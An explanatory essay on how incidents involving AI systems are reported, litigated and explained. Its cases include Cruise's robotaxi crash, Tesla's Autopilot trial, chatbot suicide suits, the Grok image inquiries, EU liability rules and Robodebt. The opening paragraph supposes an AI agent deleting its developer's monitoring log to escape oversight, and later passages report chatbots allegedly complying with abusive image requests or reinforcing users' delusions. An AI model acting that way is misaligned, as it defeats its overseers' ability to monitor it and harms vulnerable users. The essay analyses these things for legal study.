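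The fourth kind of critical safety incident comes closest to requiring an explanation. Suppose an AI agent deletes a log that its developer uses to monitor it. The agent might have been trying to escape monitoring or to free disk space, and only the first would count as deception. The developer must therefore judge why the agent acted, and in New York and Illinois it has 72 hours to do so. A company that is unsure has an obvious reason to choose the innocent explanation, and the state may then never learn of the event.

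Many harms fall outside the American definitions. The weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose confidential data would not qualify, because it injured nobody and did not involve a model deceiving its developer. If the delivery company's dispatch agent ran on a frontier model, the cyclist's broken collarbone would count only if sending the robot into the cycle lane amounted to "loss of control". The laws do not define that term, and the agent was choosing routes as the company intended, so the developer could argue that nobody had lost control of it.

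All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in California in 2027. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to do so. New York's law preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, so filing a report does not concede liability.

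Sector rules narrow the European duty further. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins's summary of the draft guidance, companies in areas that already have equivalent reporting duties, such as critical infrastructure, would use Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental rights. In the United States, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the California and New York laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge, because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws that they consider too burdensome.

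### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

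Engineers soon found out why the taxi had moved again. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, concluded that the software had wrongly classified the collision as an impact on the side of the car. Cruise had designed its cars to leave traffic after some collisions, so the taxi began to pull over. The software had also lost track of the woman, although her legs were visible to one of the cameras. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to a crash.

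Cruise got into greater trouble over what it told officials. On 3 October its staff met city, state and federal officials and played them a video of the crash. They planned to let the video show what happened and did not mention the dragging. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings, so some officials may not have seen the taxi move again. Statements to journalists stressed the human driver's part and left out the dragging, as did Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator.

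California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency and had received the full video only on 13 October. Cruise replied that it had shown the department the whole video at their first meeting. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing and self-driving passenger services, also suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers without a driver. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide within days, its chief executive resigned in November, and the company dismissed nine senior staff in December.

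Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with officials and published the firm's report in January 2024. The lawyers interviewed 88 people and found that more than 100 employees had known of the dragging before the meetings on 3 October. They blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive anyone. Cruise paid for the investigation, which is a reason for caution about the lawyers' lenient view of intent. Their account of the facts is easier to trust because much of it damaged their client.

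In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for filing reports that omitted the dragging. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept to the terms of the agreement. The admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's view that nobody had meant to mislead, though a company may admit more than lawyers can prove about any one employee.

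Both federal agencies fined Cruise for how it had explained the event, not for the software's mistake. The state's suspension did more damage to the business than the $2 million in fines, and it was based partly on the danger of the cars. Even so, if Cruise had given a frank account on 3 October, it would probably have faced only a recall and a difficult few months. In December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi service.

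A company that has studied the Cruise case will take more care to report everything its car did, but it has less reason to publish an explanation of why. The fullest public explanation of the crash came from firms that Cruise hired while it was trying to regain regulators' trust. A company under less pressure might have kept the engineering analysis private.

### Cases from 2026

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it had begun that summer. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), the agency was examining possible violations of consumer protection law and had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs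 testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC has published no findings on what caused any of the incidents. The subpoenas could produce internal analyses that outsiders have never seen, but the agency is asking whether the companies treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, and it may settle or drop that question without making the analyses public.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company said nobody had been hurt and paused its driverless freeway rides across the country. No official finding appears to explain why the cars behaved this way. The software might have failed to recognise the closure, or recognised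 it and planned a way through, and these faults would need different repairs.

Waymo also published an analysis in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This average is good evidence about ordinary driving, but it is little help in judging how the cars handle something as rare as a line of police cars. By 30 November Waymo had issued two safety recalls, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), and it had no fix yet for one of them.

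British and European regulators opened several inquiries into Grok, xAI's chatbot, in early 2026. Grok is built into the social network X, and users had found that it would turn ordinary photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. On 12 January Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began to investigate whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content and taken suitable steps to protect users. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Britain's data protection regulator opened investigations of X and xAI on 3 February. On 26 January the European Commission began to examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its platform, and Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry in February.

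The announcements that opened these inquiries listed duties that the companies might have broken, but did not explain why Grok had complied with the requests. Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, suggested in January that hostile prompts might sometimes make Grok do something unexpected. That explanation fits poorly with the large number of users who got such images simply by asking. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok on its platform from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. If the company could add that restriction within weeks, the earlier lack of it is probably a large part of why Grok complied. Regulators would still need xAI's internal records to learn whether its staff had foreseen the problem and whether they had trained the model to refuse.

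Without waiting for those answers, EU lawmakers amended the AI Act in the summer to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The amendments also put the AI Office in charge of supervising AI systems built into very large online platforms, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so that office would now handle a similar failure on X. To enforce the ban, it would need evidence of what a system generates and of the safeguards around it, but it would not have to establish why the model had failed to refuse.

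## How do courts decide whether an AI system caused the harm?

A regulator's fine normally goes to the state, so people who want compensation for an injury usually have to settle with the company or sue it. Most who sue over an AI system claim negligence, product liability or both. They must prove that the defendant's carelessness or product caused the harm, but they can often do so without explaining how the system works internally.

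### Negligence and defective products

To win in negligence, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken, and that this caused her a loss the law compensates. In the invented delivery robot case, the cyclist would rely on the tester's report about capes and the managers' decision to launch anyway. She would have to show that a reasonable company would have fixed the problem before launching and that the fix would have kept the robot out of her way, but she would not have to show what the network computed at the time.

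In product liability cases, courts judge the product instead of the company's conduct. Catherine Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts how American courts came to hold manufacturers liable for defective goods even when they had taken all reasonable care, partly because victims struggled to prove what had gone wrong inside a factory. A manufacturing defect makes one unit differ from its blueprint, as when a bottle explodes because of a crack in the glass. A design defect is a flaw in the blueprint. A product can also be defective because its warnings are inadequate. Copies of an AI model are normally identical, so most claims about AI concern design or warnings.

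American courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must typically show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Sharkey reports that most courts now apply some form of risk-utility test to design claims, though a claimant in Florida can win on consumer expectations alone.

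The cyclist could meet the first test with evidence of what the robot did, if a jury agreed that people expect such a machine to give way to a bicycle in the rain. The test is less helpful when a technology is too new for people to have settled expectations, or when advertising has inflated what they expect. For the second test, her expert could propose software that measures an object's speed from successive camera images, and run both it and the robot's original software on the same footage. The expert would compare collisions, needless stops and cost, all of which can be observed without looking inside the network.

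Some courts also let a jury infer a defect from a malfunction in normal use. Rabb (2026) reported in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* that a Florida appeals court had upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017. This inference is harder to apply to a chatbot that gives bad advice than to a car that explodes, because people may disagree about whether the chatbot malfunctioned.

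### Proving the cause

The defect or carelessness must usually be a but-for cause of the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. It must also be a proximate cause, meaning that its link to the harm is close enough for the law to impose liability. This often depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm. An injury can have several proximate causes, and a company can be liable for one of them even if someone else was more to blame.

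In a civil case, the claimant has to prove each point on the balance of probabilities. Suppose experts simulate the robot collision 100 times with better software, varying the rain and the cyclist's position, and the robot avoids her in 70 of the runs. If the judge accepts that the simulations represent the real evening, the cyclist has proved a but-for cause and can recover her full loss. If the robot avoids her in only 45, she loses on this point, even though the better software would have prevented almost half of such collisions and an engineer would still recommend it.

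Claimants need documents and experts to prove that an AI system caused the harm. In the United States, they obtain a company's documents through discovery, and a judge can penalise a party that fails to produce them. The judge also decides whether an expert is qualified, uses reliable methods and would help the jury. Machine-generated records raise further questions of admissibility. A lawsuit over a Tesla crash in Florida shows how much these steps can matter.

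### The crash in Key Largo

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along a two-lane road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes what followed. McGee pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road. The screen displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake. About a minute later, he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 mph, crossed a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

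The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian. It sounded no alert and did not brake. Autopilot shut down with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, and the car did not record why. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had also disabled the automatic emergency braking.

It took the claimants years to learn what the car had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla within moments and then marked its own copy for deletion. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy on its central database. Two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. Tesla maintained that it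 did not have the snapshot.

In 2024 the claimants' lawyers recovered the computers from the police and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who found the data in a forensic copy within minutes. He also found proof that Tesla had received it on the night of the crash. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied any attempt to hide evidence. Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to repay the claimants' costs of recovering it.

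The recovered data helped both sides. A video reconstruction showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. The car was traveling at 62 mph, or 91 feet per second, and a rough estimate puts its stopping distance at about 143 feet with full braking at 0.9 g. Automatic braking at 170 feet could therefore have narrowly prevented the crash. An audible warning at that distance would have come too late, because a driver who took one second to react would still have hit the Tahoe at about 41 mph. But McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds, if he had been looking.

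### What the experts could and could not say

The claimants also argued that Tesla's design had encouraged McGee to stop watching the road. Their expert, forensic engineer Alan Moore, gave five opinions about Autopilot, and Judge Bloom admitted three: that it monitored drivers poorly, that it operated on roads it was not designed for, and that it failed to warn or brake for obstacles it had detected. She excluded the other two, that Tesla had trained its customers too little and that it had taken a risk by using "beta" software, because he had not explained how he reached them.

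Moore's opinion on monitoring relied on the car's logs. Autopilot locked drivers out for the rest of a drive if they ignored repeated warnings to keep their hands on the wheel. This had happened to McGee 23 times in three months, including once on the day of the crash. He could clear the lockout by stopping, putting the car in park and setting off again, which took him two and a half minutes on average. Moore argued that a one-week lockout would have prevented the crash, because McGee would have been either driving without Autopilot or paying more attention to avoid losing it.

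Tesla replied that longer lockouts would have changed the timing of all later ones, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that evening. The judge found this persuasive but left it for the jury to weigh, because an expert's opinion has to be reliable, not certain. Moore's "empirical study" of how drivers respond to lockouts consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. The judge agreed that this was hardly a study but let him draw on the conversations as professional experience. She also noted that Tesla had since adopted a one-week lockout.

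Both of the claimants' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot. The claimants needed evidence from which a jury could conclude that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash, but they did not have to rule out that he would have been distracted anyway.

The plaintiffs also did not have to establish why the car had failed to brake. Their other expert, Mary Cummings, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking system had failed independently. Moore thought that the lighting, the Tahoe's angle and the car's speed had probably contributed. An accident investigator would need to find the cause before recommending a repair, but for the design claim, the judge considered it enough that a reasonable consumer might have expected the car to warn the driver or brake in time.

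Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, tested 2019 cars from Mercedes-Benz, Subaru and Volvo to show that no car of that year would have avoided the crash. The judge excluded his daylight tests, in which the cars approached a target from behind at 25 mph, as too unlike the crash. She admitted his night tests, in which the cars approached the side of a parked vehicle at about 61 mph. The night tests were a serious answer to the claim about braking, but they did not address whether Autopilot should have been available on that road. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads, and the car could identify the type of road from its location. Cadillac already restricted a similar system to suitable roads.

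The claimants could also point to a 2017 NTSB recommendation as evidence of what a careful manufacturer could have done. After a no-blame investigation of a different Tesla crash, the NTSB had urged carmakers to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

### From $129 million to $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% to blame (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2025). The jury put the claimants' losses at $129 million, according to Hoodline (2026), and added $200 million in punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla* gives Tesla's share for each claimant, and the full losses in the table are calculated from those shares.

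| | Estate of Naibel Benavides Leon | Dillon Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | $19.47 million | $23.1 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | Shared | Shared | $200 million |
| Total Tesla must pay | | | $242.57 million |

Tesla did not have to pay the other 67%, or $86.43 million. McGee had settled with the claimants separately and was not a defendant at the trial. The jury awarded punitive damages against Tesla alone, so its division of fault did not reduce them.

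Jurors do not have to explain their reasoning, so the verdict reveals little about what was wrong with the car. A commentary from Marquette University Law School infers that they accepted the arguments about unsuitable roads and inattentive drivers. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, assumes that they also accepted the argument about braking. The dispute over the missing data may have influenced them too, and a person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it probably had a significant effect. If so, part of the award punishes Tesla for its conduct after the crash, much as the fines against Cruise punished misleading reports.

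In a motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that the judge should have excluded evidence about the data and statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk. Judge Bloom rejected the motion in a ruling made public on 20 February 2026. According to the Insurance Journal (2026), she wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla had declined to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

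Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The Chamber of Commerce argues in its brief that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety feature without others that were not yet standard, and that companies will respond by leaving such features out. This argument is strongest for automatic braking, which can cause collisions if a car brakes for something that isn't there. It is weaker for restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, which would have limited it to the use Tesla recommended.

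Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla wants the cap based only on its own share of the compensatory damages, which would limit punitive damages to $127.71 million and reduce the total to $170.28 million. A cap based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages would leave the award unchanged. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending after both briefs were filed on 9 July.

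One verdict is also weak evidence of how other juries will decide. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the jury cleared Tesla. Marquette University Law School points out that the driver in that case had been drinking, while the Florida victims were bystanders.

### Chatbots and a person's own act

Lawsuits over chatbots raise two problems that hardly came up in the Tesla case. First, a car is plainly a product, but a chatbot is software that produces words, and courts have traditionally excluded services and ideas from product liability. Second, in the most serious cases, the user's own act was the immediate cause of death.

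In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, and Google, which had ties to the company. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had taken his own life after months of conversations with the service's chatbot characters. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

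The distinction between design and ideas works well for an age check but is harder to apply to a model that tends to agree with whatever a distressed user tells it, because that tendency comes from training but appears only in the text it produces. Sharkey would instead ask whether a technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm, since that was why courts created product liability. Her approach would bring most popular chatbots under product liability law, but it gives judges little guidance on a small service with few users.

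The court in Garcia's case ruled only that her allegations, if true, could support a claim. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

Courts once commonly treated suicide, with some exceptions, as an independent act that broke the chain of causation. Many now ask whether the defendant could have foreseen it or had a duty to prevent it. Claimants can draw an analogy to the Tesla case, where McGee's inattention did not clear Tesla because driver carelessness was the danger that better monitoring was meant to reduce. A chatbot company likewise knows that some users will be in crisis. But a user's knowledge of the risks can weaken a claim. Judge Bloom cited the Garcia ruling for the principle that someone who already understood a product's risks may be unable to blame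 the harm on a missing warning.

But-for causation is harder to prove in chatbot cases than in a car crash. Chat logs usually record the whole conversation, and researchers could test whether a different version of the model would have replied more safely. But no test of the model can show what the person would then have done. Juries have to judge that from the person's history, the timing of events and the testimony of people who knew the person.

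The difficulty of proving causation is central to *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed in California in August 2025 after he took his own life. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependence, and that its systems flagged many of his messages about self-harm without ending the conversations. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It answered that he had been at risk before he used the chatbot, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The allegation about flagged messages matters even if nobody can explain the model's replies, because it concerns what the company knew and how it responded.

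Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, some over suicides and others over delusions or breakdowns. In December the heirs of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Adams was a bystander, like the victims in Key Largo, so the companies cannot argue that she accepted the risk or broke the terms of use. Her heirs still have to link the conversations to what her son did. The Raine case and these later suits were pending at the start of 2026.

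The March 2026 jury verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction may encourage these claimants. The case was about design features meant to keep people using the services, not about particular posts, and the jury accepted that such features could cause psychological harm even though users choose to keep scrolling. But the verdict doesn't bind other courts, and a feed of other people's posts differs from a chatbot that writes its own replies.

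### Laws that make proof easier

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises after release, from an update or from what the system learns, if the product is still under the manufacturer's control.

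The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the Directive makes this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must also presume certain facts unless the company disproves them.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose evidence the court ordered | The product was defective |
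| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Despite disclosure, technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

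The last presumption is meant partly for AI cases. The Directive's preamble gives the example of a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining an AI system's inner workings. The presumption's practical benefit is unclear, since a claimant who can show that a defect is "likely" may already be close to proving it on the balance of probabilities. It should help more in countries whose courts require greater certainty in civil cases.

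In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume that a company's fault had led to the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each member state's own rules therefore still govern negligence claims and claims for harms outside the Product Liability Directive, such as a job lost because software wrongly rejected an application.

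Since January 2026, a narrower law in California, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. An AI system is not a legal person, so that defence could have left the victim with nobody to sue. Under AB 316, the delivery company could not escape liability by arguing that its dispatch agent chose the cycle lane without human approval. It could still argue that the cyclist would have fallen anyway, that someone else was partly to blame, or that nobody could have foreseen the agent's choice. That last argument is close to the one the law bars, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish them. AB 316 also does not help a claimant prove that the system was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

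### Compliance and causes

In *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, written while the AI Liability Directive was still a proposal, the legal scholar Ljupcho Grozdanovski criticises the European approach to proof. He argues that both directives mainly help courts find out whether a company complied with standards such as those in the AI Act. He thinks a fair trial also requires an explanation of how the system worked and why it produced the harmful output, because without one neither claimants nor defendants can properly argue their case.

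The criticism applies to the presumption based on safety rules. Suppose the delivery company had broken a binding rule to test its robots in all the weather they would face. The cyclist could use that breach to establish that the robot was defective, and if her injury was typical of poorly tested robots, the court would presume the causal link too. She could win without anyone discovering that the software had misjudged her speed because of her cape. For now, though, this presumption will have a limited role in AI cases because the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

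The other presumptions do not depend on compliance. One applies when the product obviously malfunctioned, and another applies when proof is excessively difficult but there is evidence that a defect or causal link is likely. Courts can order companies to disclose test results and logs as well as compliance documents, and to present them in an understandable form. A company that wants to rebut a presumption also has a strong reason to investigate, since the best rebuttal is often a convincing account of what happened. But it need not publish its findings if it settles, and the Directive does not expressly require it to run new experiments on its model.

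Grozdanovski's claim about fairness is harder to accept in full. In the Tesla case, neither side could establish why the car had failed to brake, yet both could argue in detail about the lockouts, the choice of road and McGee's own conduct. Requiring a full account of the software before a court could rule would often favour the company, which holds most of the evidence. It would also tempt courts to rely on plausible but untested explanations. His argument is much stronger when the dispute is entirely about the software's output, as when a bank's software refuses a loan and the applicant cannot tell whether it used the wrong income or treated her unfairly.

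## When must an automated decision be explained?

Software can also harm people through decisions about them, such as refusing a loan, stopping a benefit or rejecting a job application. It is usually clear what happened, but the person wants to know why the decision went against her and whether it was lawful.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Suppose a woman asks a bank why it refused her a loan. The bank might describe the general rules its software follows, which add points for income and a settled address, deduct points for debt, and reject anyone who scores below 60. It might explain her own result by telling her that she scored 48 and lost 24 points for €8,000 of debt. Or it might justify the refusal by showing that the debt is hers, that the law allows the bank to use these factors, and that people with scores like hers often fail to repay.

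A complete explanation can reveal that a decision was unlawful. If the software had deducted ten points because the applicant was a woman, the bank could explain the refusal exactly and still have no justification for it. (Ethicists use "justification" in a related sense, in contrast to an excuse.)

In the United States, lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons, or tell them they can ask for those reasons. People in the European Union have a broader right to an explanation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), clarified that right in February 2025.

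### A phone contract for €10 a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. People can usually contest such a decision, give their own view and ask for a human to step in. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this entitled a person to an explanation of their own case.

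In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal.

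In 2019 an Austrian court held that the agency had broken the GDPR. But the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the agency had already told CK enough. CK challenged the city's decision, and a Vienna court asked the CJEU what the agency owed her. The Vienna court's expert thought she needed the data used, the mathematical formula, and her value on each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it had used that formula.

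The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in terms she could understand, but it did not adopt the expert's list. She must be able to tell which of her data the agency used, and the agency cannot refuse to explain because the calculation is complicated. It need not disclose the whole algorithm. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. The agency would also have to explain any difference between the score it sent her and the one that led to the refusal.

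The agency cannot avoid these duties just by claiming a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much CK may see. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's data. Austrian law had generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

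Confidential review matters because a plain-language explanation can be false. CK had reason to be suspicious because the refusal contradicted a very good score, but most people would have no such clue. A court that can see the formula and the scores can check whether the explanation is true.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask a deployer, such as a bank or an employer, what role an AI system played in a decision about them and what the decision's main elements were. The right covers most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not apply where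 other EU law already provides the same right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

Article 86 matters most when a human takes part in the decision. Lawmakers deliberately made it wider than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, according to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. If a bank clerk reviews the software's score and then refuses a loan, the GDPR right may not apply, but Article 86 could.

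The difference is smaller than when lawmakers first proposed Article 86 of the AI Act. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) argues that Article 86 will add little in practice.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act kept its original start date of 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has delayed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Until then, a bank could argue that its software does not yet count as high-risk. Even after that date, the Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, so a bank that keeps its old scoring software might avoid the duty to explain its decisions for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August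 2030 even if their design does not change.

### "You would have been approved if"

The CJEU's suggestion about different data resembles what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Suppose the bank's software gives 2 points for every €1,000 of yearly income and 4 for every year at the same address, and deducts 3 for every €1,000 of debt. The woman needs 60 points. She earns €30,000, owes €8,000 and has lived at her address for three years.

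| Case | Income | Debt | Address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her application | 60 | −24 | 12 | 48 |
| Income of €36,000 | 72 | −24 | 12 | 60 |
| Debt of €4,000 | 60 | −12 | 12 | 60 |
| Six years at her address | 60 | −24 | 24 | 60 |

A bank could tell a rejected applicant, "You would have been approved if you had owed €4,000 less." She can understand this without knowing the bank's formula, and it gives her something to aim for. This kind of explanation also works for a neural network that nobody can fully interpret, because the bank can change the inputs and rerun the software until the answer changes.

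All three counterfactuals in the table are true, so the bank can choose which to give her. Suppose €4,000 of the recorded debt belongs to someone else with her name. If the bank mentions the debt, she may spot the mistake, and correcting it would get her the loan. If it mentions only her income, she may spend a year looking for a better-paid job.

A counterfactual also doesn't show whether the rule is fair or lawful. Points for a settled address favour older people over students and recent immigrants, and the bank would need evidence that the address helps predict repayment. The counterfactual may also be out of date when she applies again, because the bank may have changed its software. More counterfactuals would help her, but they would also reveal more of the formula. From the three in the table, she could work out that €4,000 of debt counts as much as €6,000 of income.

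### Robodebt

When a government uses a faulty system on thousands of people, the government or parliament can set up a public inquiry, a temporary body that examines the whole scheme. An inquiry can follow a decision through several departments over many years, but it cannot punish or compensate anyone, and the government need not follow its recommendations. Ministers rarely want an inquiry into their own conduct. Australia's royal commission on Robodebt, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, began in August 2022, three months after a change of government.

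Robodebt was a scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it relied heavily on "income averaging", which the government used in a way that was inaccurate and unlawful. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, although each fortnight's benefit depended on income in that fortnight.

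Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job and had no income in the second half. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100 in that fortnight.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
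| Benefit he correctly received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due according to averaging | None claimed | A$50 |

Averaging makes it look as if he received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850. He actually owes nothing.

The software did this arithmetic correctly and used no machine learning. The faults were the rule people had given it and the government's decision to treat the result as a debt unless the person disproved it, often with payslips several years old. British sub-postmasters faced a similar burden of proof in the Post Office Horizon scandal.

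Government lawyers warned officials in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would not be lawful without a change in legislation. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept using averaging until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. In her preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

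The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. The scheme saved only A$406 million of the A$4.7 billion it was meant to save, according to InQueensland (2023).

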